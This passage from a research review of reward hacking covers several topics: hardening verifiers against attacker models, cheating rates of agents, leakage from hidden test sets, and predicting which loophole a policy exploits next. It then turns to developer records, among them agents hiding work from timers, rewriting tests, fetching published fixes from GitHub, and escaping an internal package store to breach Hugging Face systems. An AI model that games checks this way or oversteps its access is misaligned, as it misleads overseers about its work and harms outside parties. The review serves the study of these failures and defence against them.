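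After isolation, attackers who could see the source sometimes succeeded more often. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 82.4% to 89.9% on Terminal Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 64.2% to 74.2% on KernelBench. Isolation blocked one whole class of exploit, but attackers who could read the tests mostly shifted to exploiting the tests instead.

A Terminal Bench task that asks for a bug fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, shows why patching checks one at a time is slow. After isolation, the attacker got past the tests through files that were still allowed into the sandbox. The fixing model narrowed the list of files allowed in and added tests of its own. The attacker got around the new tests, the fixing model rebuilt the check that had failed, and the attacker got around that one too. This happened several times before the verifier could check the answers independently and confirm that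 every test had run. Opus 5, with the source visible, then failed to get past it in all three attempts.

On a KernelBench task, the verifier needed five repairs before the weaker model's three attacks all failed, and the loop then recorded it as robust. Opus 5 still found an exploit, which moved the real work to a place that the timer didn't measure. The weaker model's failure had shown only that it couldn't find another exploit in three attempts.

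A patch to a check usually blocks one use of an ability that the agent keeps, while a structural repair removes the ability. On a SETA task about managing background processes, three successive repairs added checks on how the processes behaved, and each time the attacker produced a better imitation. The fourth repair also removed the agent's permission to modify the original programs, a restriction that doesn't depend on anticipating what an imitation will look like. The weaker model's next three attacks failed, as did three by Opus 5 with access to the source. This is a single case with few attempts, but it fits the general pattern.

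### Repeated search and the attacker's access

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the rounds themselves helped by comparing the loop with a single large repair. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated verifier, with at most 45 tries, and had the fixing model address them all at once. With the gates in place, Opus 5 could still break the repaired verifiers in 83.3% of attempts with the source visible, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Dropping the gates lowered the single-repair figure to 72.5%, but legitimate solves fell to 83.0%.

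The full loop cost about six times as much, roughly $153 against $25 for the whole set, so extra spending may explain part of its advantage. But the Astropy task suggests that the order also matters. Opus 5 succeeded there in all three attempts against the verifier repaired in one go. Attacks collected against the old verifier include none aimed at the flaws in its replacement.

Giving the weaker model the verifier's source made an even larger difference. When the weaker model didn't have it, 15 rounds of repair lowered Opus 5's success rate with the source visible only from 96.1% to 91.2%. This supports the idea that information can partly make up for a lack of capability, at least across the gap between these models. Letting the fixing model change the output specification also mattered, since the final rate was 86.6% when it couldn't.

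### The cost to legitimate solutions

Without any of the three gates, attacks with the source visible succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% under the full procedure. But the legitimate solve rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, with most of the drop in the first two rounds, after which it was 74.8%.

Such a verifier can be worse for training even though it is harder to attack. Suppose a policy tries to solve tasks honestly half the time and cheats the other half. At the rates for attackers with the source, cheating accounts for 45% of rewarded outputs under the stricter verifier, which lacks the gates, and 41% under the full procedure. At the rates for attackers without hints, the stricter verifier is slightly better, at 10% against 12%. A repair that blocks honest work raises the share of reward that goes to cheating unless it also blocks enough cheating to compensate.

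The gates overlap, so removing one at a time did less harm. Without replay, legitimate solves fell to 87.6%, while removing either of the other gates left them about the same. The blind solve can still catch failures that replay misses. On an image classifier task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a fresh solution failed because it needed a file that the narrowed list no longer allowed. The fixing model restored the file and kept the new checks.

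Even with the gates, hardening lowered the rate of legitimate solves on some benchmarks. On SETA, the rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5. These figures may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers counted any rewarded run as a legitimate solve. If a model had cheated despite being asked to do the task honestly, blocking the cheat would also lower the rate.

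### What three attempts can establish

Across the three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally break 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%). Three failures are limited evidence that a task can no longer be broken, because a task with a true success rate of 20% per attempt would produce them about half the time. For any single task with three failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 63%, the rate at which all three attempts would fail about one time in twenty.

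Training puts far more pressure on a verifier than three attempts do. Zeng and colleagues prompted their attackers to cheat but did not train them against the verifier. The prompt probably made attacks more frequent than they would be early in ordinary training, but each attacker started with no memory of what had worked before. The researchers leave the effect of hardened verifiers on training to future work.

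They also chose Terminal Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the results provide little information about tasks too hard for the weaker model, where a rare exploit can do the most damage. The attackers were current models, so the study can't show how long the repairs would last against later ones.

### Agents that nobody asked to cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents cheat under ordinary instructions that don't mention cheating or monitoring. It gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In the unhardened version, the workspace contained grading scripts and files that could give away answers, as in many public benchmarks.

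Thaman then removed unneeded files, randomized intermediate outputs, verified each step, and moved the grader outside the sandbox with strict rules for reading submissions. With all four measures in place, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

No single measure came close to this. The protected grader alone left the rate at 3.8%, and each of the other three left it between 4.1% and 5.2%. If the four had worked independently, combining them would have left about 1.3%. The actual rate was slightly lower, so the measures covered mostly different exploits. A group of language-model judges that make the same mistakes gains much less from being combined.

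The 0.8% figure isn't comparable with the success rates of deliberate attackers because it includes exploit attempts that earned no reward and comes from fixed models that had no chance to adapt to the hardened version. Thaman detected exploits by applying fixed rules to activity logs and notes that these rules may miss new strategies, so the measured rates are lower bounds. One would expect the exploits that remain after hardening to use such strategies.

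Exploits were rare in task chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The fifth step was also the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. But the chains also got longer at that point, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, and each model ran only five chains of each length. If Thaman's explanation is right, hidden tests make stored answers useless but may also make agents more inclined to look for other shortcuts.

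Harder tasks had a similar effect. Thaman lengthened honest solutions from a median of 12 tool calls to 23 while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Claude is too small to be significant on its own. A verifier that no agent exploits on easy tasks may therefore be exploited on harder ones. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening unless evaluations keep developing along with the models.

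### How a reused hidden test set wears out

Hidden tests protect a reward only while they stay hidden, and every score reveals something about them. Suppose an agent can see a test's 20 yes-or-no questions but not the answers, and its score is the fraction it gets right. The agent can answer yes to everything, then change one answer at a time. If the score rises, the correct answer to that question is no, and if it falls, the correct answer is yes. After 21 submissions the agent knows every answer, even if it understands none of the questions.

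If the score is instead 1 for a perfect paper and 0 for anything else, each failure rules out just one of the 2²⁰ possible papers. An agent that can only guess may need up to 1,048,576 submissions. All-or-nothing scoring therefore protects the same answer key for about 50,000 times as many submissions, but it also gives a policy no credit for partial progress, which makes learning harder.

A careful attacker needs fewer than 21 submissions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that, for a fixed number of possible answers per question, the number of submissions needed to recover n answers grows only about as fast as n/log n. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that attackers can recover hidden answers from noisy scores under several common scoring formulas, so adding noise isn't a complete defense.

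An attacker can also inflate a score without learning every answer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a study of machine learning competitions, describes an attacker who submits k random answer sheets for n yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score at least half, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final score exceeds one half by an amount that grows roughly with √(k/n). With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, direct calculation gives a score of about 61%. The same method scores 50% on new questions, because the earlier scores contain no information about them.

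Test scores can be inflated without any attempt to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who predicts random labels from 10,000 random variables. The analyst uses hidden data to confirm which variables look promising, builds a predictor from 500 of them, and tests it on the same hidden data. The reported accuracy is over 63%, although no predictor's true accuracy can exceed 50%.

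#### Measuring the wear

Dwork and colleagues also bound how much feedback a hidden set can give before its scores lose their guarantee. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, an agent can have seen at most 2ᵏ different histories, so there are at most 2ᵏ submissions that it might make next. Let β be the probability that a submission chosen in advance gets a misleading score. For the submission that the agent actually makes,

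$$\Pr(\text{misleading score}) \le 2^{k}\beta.$$

With 1,000 hidden tests, a program chosen in advance has at most an e⁻²⁰ chance, or about two in a billion, of scoring at least 10 percentage points above its true pass rate. After 10 bits of feedback, this bound rises to about two in a million. After 29 bits, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. With 2,000 tests, the bound doesn't reach 1 until about 58 bits.

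A pass/fail verdict uses up at most one bit of this allowance, while an exact score out of 1,000 can use about ten. Verdicts that are nearly always the same use much less than one bit each. If an agent makes 1,000 submissions and passes at most twice, only about 500,000 sequences of verdicts are possible, so all 1,000 verdicts together use at most about 19 bits. A policy therefore uses up a hidden test suite's allowance slowly while it almost never passes, and faster once passes become common.

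A training run with 500,000 outputs can easily exceed any such allowance. The guarantee then no longer applies, though the tests may still work. Limits of this kind assume an agent that makes the best possible use of its feedback. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient way to answer such questions with a hidden set whose size grows with the square root of their number, so a set ten times as large can support about a hundred times as many questions. The paper also notes that no efficient method can do much better for arbitrary questions.

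Real test sets often stay reliable longer than worst-case analysis suggests. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a competition where 200 teams made almost 1,800 submissions, scored on 3,600 hidden examples. They suggest that competitors who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one learn very little about the hidden answers.

#### Slowing the wear

Blum and Hardt turn this observation into a scoring rule called the Ladder. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The worst-case error then grows with the cube root of log(k)/n instead of √(k/n). Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, compares a submission's results on visible and hidden data. It reports the visible result if the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it reports the hidden result with added noise and deducts one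 from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

Both methods suit an outside evaluation better than a training reward. A policy learns from small differences between its outputs, and the Ladder hides them. But developers could use either method to decide which version of a model to keep, so that their trusted check on total exploitation doesn't become unreliable along with the reward.

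The simplest remedy for the reward itself is to generate new tests for every attempt, so that there is no fixed set of answers to learn. This doesn't help against flaws that all the tests share, such as the missing error cases in the Lua example.

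## Which loophole is exploited after one is closed

Closing one loophole usually leaves others open, so the value of the repair depends on how soon the policy learns to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict this from exposure, which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the verifier accepts it. They also simulated patches by blocking one pattern, then recorded which one the policy exploited instead.

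### Predicting the first exploit

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained on math problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward came from a language-model judge that compared its answer with a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns known to fool such judges, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", and messages telling the judge that the answer is correct. They submitted each pattern to the judge on 471 problems to measure its false-positive rate, and sampled 4,000 outputs from the policy to measure how often it produced each pattern.

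The policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses, too few for any of them to become common in a short run. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of the answers replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies. The same judge, with the same false-positive rates, then scored policies that favored different loopholes.

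The main experiment consisted of 36 training runs with seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 responses per step. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest initial exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six runs, and the one that the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited was neither the most often accepted nor the most often produced.

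A judge's general accuracy did not predict how well it resisted exploitation. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

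These results come from short runs of one small policy, and the researchers had planted the patterns. A larger policy might find loopholes that none of the 14 patterns cover.

### How long exploitation takes to begin

Exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher. If x is the number of rewarded exploits per step that the starting policy would produce, the fitted relation for the step t at which exploitation begins is

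$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x,$$

which is close to t = 280/x. Suppose the policy produces a pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the pattern earns about 3.1 rewards per step, and exploitation should begin around step 91.

A pattern with the same acceptance rate that appears once in 10,000 responses earns 0.015 rewards per step, or about five in a run of 300 steps. Exploiting it would take 200 times as long, about 18,000 steps, if the law held that far, which nobody has tested. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step, more than 100 times this pattern's exposure.

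The winning patterns received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, which roughly fits the hypothesis that this number is fixed. The rewards accumulated faster than the patterns' starting exposure implied, because each reward made the pattern more common.

The law could be wrong in either direction at very low exposure. Planted patterns tended to fade from the policy's outputs unless the judge accepted them, so a rare one might disappear before it earned enough rewards. But in six extra runs with only two planted patterns each, exploitation began after 62% to 73% of the predicted time, so a developer who used the main runs to estimate a margin would have overestimated it for these runs.

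### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer has an advantage of

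$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If an exploit is the only one of the eight answers that passes, its advantage is 2.47. If five honest answers also pass, its advantage is 0.54. If all eight pass, every answer has an advantage of zero.

The researchers compared hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight tries, with easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems. It appeared in seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold on easy problems, even though the judges accepted planted patterns equally often on both sets.

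A pattern's failures also count. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, its average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

With f = 60%, this is 0.96 at an average acceptance of 21%, typical of the hard problems, and −0.08 at 64%, typical of the easy ones. Training therefore reinforces the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones.

This threshold can make a partial repair more effective than the onset law suggests. If retraining the judge lowers f from 60% to 15%, exposure falls by a factor of four. But if the average response passes 21% of the time, the pattern also does worse than average, so training makes it rarer. This protection depends on how well the policy does on its tasks. On problems where only 5% of responses pass, training would still reinforce a pattern that passes 15% of the time.

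The formula also averages over problems. If a judge always accepts a pattern on 15% of them, a policy that can recognize those problems could still exploit the pattern there.

The two problem sets also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. *CATCH* (2026), a testbed with deliberate loopholes in coding tasks, provides similar evidence. According to Lyu and colleagues, it shows that the timing of hacking depends on how often the model hacks at the start and how hard it is to earn reward.

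### What happened when one pattern was blocked

To simulate patches, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected one pattern from the first step onward. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate gave different predictions of which loophole would be exploited after the patch, and they recorded both predictions before training.

In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy had exploited a different pattern in the original runs, and it exploited that pattern again.

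In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. With one judge, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. With the other, the predicted next pattern was text posing as a system message. The judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses, so using it would have earned little extra reward. The policy moved instead to false claims of authority, which ranked third by exposure. Exposure therefore predicted three of the four winning patterns, and the false-positive rate predicted none.

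Blocking the loophole the policy originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The researchers tested the policy every 10 steps, so the delays span only one or two evaluations, and each delay comes from a single run. These measurements are too coarse to determine the margin precisely, but they rule out a large margin in these two cases.

The onset law predicts a short delay whenever the next loophole has almost the same exposure as the first. Consider a judge with four loopholes and a policy that writes 256 responses per step:

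| Loophole | Share of responses | Acceptance rate | Rewards per step | Predicted onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 | 91 |
| B | 1% | 90% | 2.3 | 122 |
| C | 0.5% | 60% | 0.77 | 365 |
| D | 0.01% | 60% | 0.015 | 18,000 |

Closing loophole A delays exploitation by only 31 steps, even if the patch works perfectly. Closing B alone does not delay it, although B is the loophole the judge accepts most often. Closing both moves the predicted onset to step 365, after a 300-step run has ended.

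These predictions are uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, so exploitation of C could still begin around step 195. To be fairly confident that a 300-step run will end before exploitation begins, developers would have to reduce every loophole to about 0.5 rewards per step, or about 0.05 for a 3,000-step run. Developers can protect a run of known length without closing every loophole, but overlooking a single one can cancel most of the benefit.

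A single patch might be enough for one judge in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepted a lone brace on 85% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3%, and almost nothing else. A policy that wrote the brace in 4% of its responses would earn about 8.7 rewards per step from it. With the brace blocked, "Thought process:" would earn at most about 0.4 per step at the frequencies in the study, and the judge would accept it much less often than an average response. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this patch, but on their account it could well hold for the whole run.

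### Later takeovers

Starting exposure predicts only which loophole the policy exploits first. In four of the extra runs, the researchers planted one pattern that was more common and another that the judge accepted more often. The policy exploited the more common pattern first in all four runs, but in three of them it later switched to the one the judge accepted more often.

In two of these runs, the judge accepted a lone brace 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. The starting policy produced the brace about four times as often as "Thought process:", and it began exploiting the brace at step 40 in both runs. It began exploiting "Thought process:" at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced the brace.

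The advantage formula explains the switch. When nearly every response is a brace, the average acceptance rate is about 69%, so another brace has no advantage, but a pattern that passes 86% of the time does. The policy can switch to that pattern only if it still produces it. In the fourth run, the more reliable pattern had disappeared by the time it would have had an advantage, so the pattern that dominated first remained dominant.

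The patterns that took over had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. By the onset law, they should have needed about 190 to 315 steps, but they took between 50 and 170. The first exploit may have made the next one easier to reach, though three cases are too few to establish that. The cases do show that a loophole can look safe at the start of training and become usable before the end.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge that grades against a list of criteria, and analyzes separately how easily a policy discovers each bias and how far it can exploit that bias. Ease of discovery may matter most over a short run, but longer training gives a policy more time to find the loopholes that yield the most reward.

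### Patching after every round

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) patched loopholes throughout training in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, whereas the patches in the masking experiment were in place from the start. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents. The model being trained, which had 30 billion parameters, proposed strategies to score well under the rules, and another language model simulated the results. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the trained model's instructions. Later strategies that broke the new rule received no reward.

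Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the environments. Most reached their highest scores early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing to the end. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later strategies kept the same exploit but changed its form to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that banned the visible form of an exploit without removing what made it work. In Zeng and colleagues' coding tasks, attackers similarly got around added checks but not the removal of a permission.

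In the environments based on real regulations, multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful exploit, but the policy still found most of the historical loopholes.

The growing count of loopholes overstates how badly patching failed, because it gives a low-scoring loophole the same weight as a high-scoring one. The setup also encouraged the search for new loopholes, because the policy could read every patch and received a bonus for beating the best score so far. A policy that learns about a patch only through its rewards would have less information.

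### Rising rewards and rising exploitation

Developers can't tell from the average reward whether a new loophole has replaced the old one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyzes training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of all outputs, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of the total. If training raises p from 40% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 75%, the average reward more than doubles, but the share of correct outputs falls from 28% to 22.5%.

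The analysis assumes that training always moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises p fastest. It divides outputs into correct ones (G), accepted but wrong ones (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the log probability that the policy produces an output from that group. The wrong share q grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

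The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct outputs. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so exploitation can reinforce itself.

Suppose the first term is −0.2 and the squared length in the second is 1. Exploits then become less common if they make up less than 20% of accepted outputs, and more common if they make up more. A patch that cuts their share from 30% to 10% would therefore turn their growth into decline. But the gradients change during training, so the threshold can change too. If the first term is zero or positive, exploits become more common whenever they make up any share of accepted outputs.

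In a simulation with a simple artificial policy, the results also depended on the initial share of exploits among accepted outputs. When that share was 10%, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The researchers also trained a 500-million-parameter language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture containing 30% exploits. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

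No monitor could have been guaranteed to detect this from the training record alone. The paper proves that prompts, outputs and verdicts have the same distribution whether the accepted outputs are correct or not, so developers need another source of information about correctness. When the researchers labeled every accepted output and used the labels to push exploits down during training, 97.2% of test answers were correct. Labeling a quarter of them still gave 95.2%. These results are encouraging for independent checks, but the exploits in this test were all closely related, and the paper's guarantee assumes that the labels cover every exploit the policy produces.

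The damage from a new loophole also depends on the behavior it rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy leveled off below that of normally trained models. When it was "python", they learned to write code followed by made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

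Egashira and colleagues found that the initial false-positive rate didn't determine which of these happened, and that accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low. A patch could therefore replace a fairly harmless exploit with a destructive one that looked rarer before training.

### Hacking that fails and then returns

Hacking can also decline for a while without any patch. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. They let the models rewrite the tests but never told them to. The same three phases appeared with both models in all five repetitions.

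During roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the tests.

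The first attempts were common but almost never succeeded, so exposure was low. A developer who measured only that version of the exploit would have underestimated the risk from a simpler one.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they added easier problems to test this, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving problems honestly, but the weaker model still went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. This test is stronger evidence for their explanation because it changed the reward from honest solutions without changing the problems.

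The study also compared several penalties for hacking. The most effective one used a signal from the model's internal activations that tracked shortcut-taking. It reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems the model solved without access to the tests from 1.2% to 12.0%. A model trained without permission to change the tests did better, solving 15.2% of the problems and hacking only 2.5% of them when the researchers later gave it access to the tests.

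### How rare a loophole an audit can find

To forecast which loophole the policy will exploit next, developers need to know how often it produces each one, which is difficult to measure for rare patterns. If a pattern never appears in the 4,000 samples that Lyu and colleagues drew, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,300. At 256 responses per step, it could still be rewarded up to 0.19 times per step on average, and by the onset law exploitation could begin around step 1,500. An audit of that size therefore provides little evidence about longer runs. Ruling out exploitation for ten times as many steps would take about ten times as many samples, and would cover only the patterns that developers know to look for.

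EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to estimate how often rarer exploits occur without so many samples. Its researchers started the model's reasoning with text that led toward an exploit and counted how often an exploit followed. They then scaled the count down according to how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. At the first checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, this method gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000.

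The method missed exploits that came from ordinary reasoning. At another early checkpoint, the reasoning before 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The trend in the estimates predicted which types of exploit would become common, but mainly by separating a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The researchers didn't test the method in reinforcement learning.

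A policy can also leave a loophole unused for a long time. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had a verifier that would accept it, and the problem descriptions contained hints that made the exploits possible to work out. The models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless their instructions told them to look for exploits.

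The researchers fine-tuned four models on some of the exploit types and tested them on the rest. When the instructions didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%. A verifier that seems secure because one model rarely tries its loopholes may therefore fail when developers train a different model on it.

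## Records of hacking that moved after a fix, and of fixes that held

Experiments with planted loopholes mostly use small models and short runs. For larger models on real tasks, most of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of what they fixed and what happened next. In some accounts, the hacking moved to another flaw in the same grader or another copy of the answer in the agent's workspace. In others, it escalated to the systems around the grader, such as the network or another company's servers.

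### Graders for GPU programs

GPU programming has a long public record of developers rebuilding graders after exploits. The task is to write a faster version of a kernel, a small GPU program. Graders such as KernelBench compare the new kernel's outputs and speed with those of a reference version.

In 2025, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write such kernels. Some of its kernels exploited the grader, including one that returned memory that could still hold the reference program's answer. Sakana's researchers responded with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for formally specifying what a kernel must do, the robust-kbench study describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some had hard-coded outputs for specific inputs, and others made assumptions about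 the numbers they would receive. *Kernel Contracts* attributes the failure to the lack of a requirement that kernels also work on input sizes outside the test set.

Two other papers from the same year reported related flaws. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, found that a new kernel could inherit the reference program's output and pass after computing only part of the answer. The researchers fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference. The fix should hold, because a kernel can't copy an answer that the grader hasn't computed yet. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the trained system moved work to where the timer didn't measure it, which produced a reported 18-fold speedup with no real gain.

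By 2026, developers were building defenses against these exploits into new graders from the start. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) combines checks during execution with a language model that reads the code, and together they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower numerical precision than required | 259 | 6.4% |
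| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving correct outputs and replaying them | 67 | 1.6% |

The year before, *CUDA-L1* had reported exploits that hide work from the timer. The newer grader catches them, but agents still produce them, so the protection depends on keeping the check in place. The most common exploit instead takes advantage of the tolerance in the correctness check. These figures can't show how many exploits the grader missed.

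Most exploits in this record belong to a few families. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* collected 15 publicly reported strategies against KernelBench from the benchmark's own repair history and from several research groups. Of these, 11 attack the timing or correctness checks. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) groups exploits into three families (hiding work in parallel processes, reusing saved results, and tampering with the environment) and counters them by running each kernel inside a complete AI framework. Its timer covers work done by any thread or process. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for another type of AI chip, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

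A short list of families is encouraging because a new grader can defend against all of them at once, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In Zeng and colleagues' hardening experiments, an attacker with source code access still beat most KernelBench verifiers after isolation and repair. The record also combines different models, tasks and graders, so it shows a succession of graders failing rather than any one policy moving from loophole to loophole.

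### Coding agents that looked up the answer

Many coding tasks come from bugs in public software. The developers of a training environment restore a project to its state before a bug was fixed, ask the agent to fix the bug, and run tests. Because the real fix is public, an agent can pass by finding it.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes two rounds of repair to such tasks. The team first removed each project's links to its online original, along with the branches and tags that could lead to later versions. Later in reinforcement learning, agents began trying to reconnect their copies to GitHub, the site that hosts the originals, or to download the project history by other means. The team kept network access, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, but blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a network-access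 keyword, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

The first repair failed only after the model had become more capable, so it would have looked like a success in a shorter run. Based on a manual inspection of the agent's activity, the team concluded that the second repair had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking. They give no rate or sample size, so readers can't tell how much hacking the inspection could have missed.

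With the blocker in place, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team takes as a sign that the model was learning to work on longer problems. Longer attempts also give an agent more chances to look for another route. The rule matches the wording of a command and doesn't limit what the network can reach, so it is less like removing a permission than like the added checks that Zeng and colleagues' attackers often got around.

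A few months later, the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) still listed retrieving the published fix, searching the web for it, and reconstructing it from the project's history among the shortcuts available to coding agents, along with altering the tests or the software that runs them. Rogero cites the paper as finding that penalizing known hacking patterns during training reduces hacking without eliminating it. The earlier success may therefore be specific to one rule and one training run.

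Removing the answer itself is a more reliable fix, but developers have to find every copy, and the copies may be in different places in each environment. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of training agents on mixed tasks, models took solutions from the version history in one environment, leftover build files in another, and a parallel source folder in a third. The researchers deleted all of these. They also isolated and restored the protected test files so that agents couldn't affect their scores by changing them.

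*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ranks the behavior of leading coding models by how far it went beyond what an engineer could legitimately access. In the mildest cases, models read parts of the project's history that were newer than the task. Others searched the version-control system's internal storage for discarded changes, and some probed the boundary of a blocked network. The mild cases are hard to block or even classify because engineers often use many of the same commands in ordinary work.

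### The patched system at OpenAI

The most serious recorded sequence began with missing files. OpenAI's agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store meant to spare them direct access to the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how agents misused this store before and after a repair. These are the main events it describes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
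|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training leave notes in the store asking for missing files, and other agents find them |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
| June 26 | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gain administrator control of the store |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads to an investigation, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
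| July 4–6 | The store crashes. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes credentials, blocks the vulnerable paths and restricts requests |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8–9 | Agents find a new way to leave messages in the store and reach the internet through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
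| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and begins containment |

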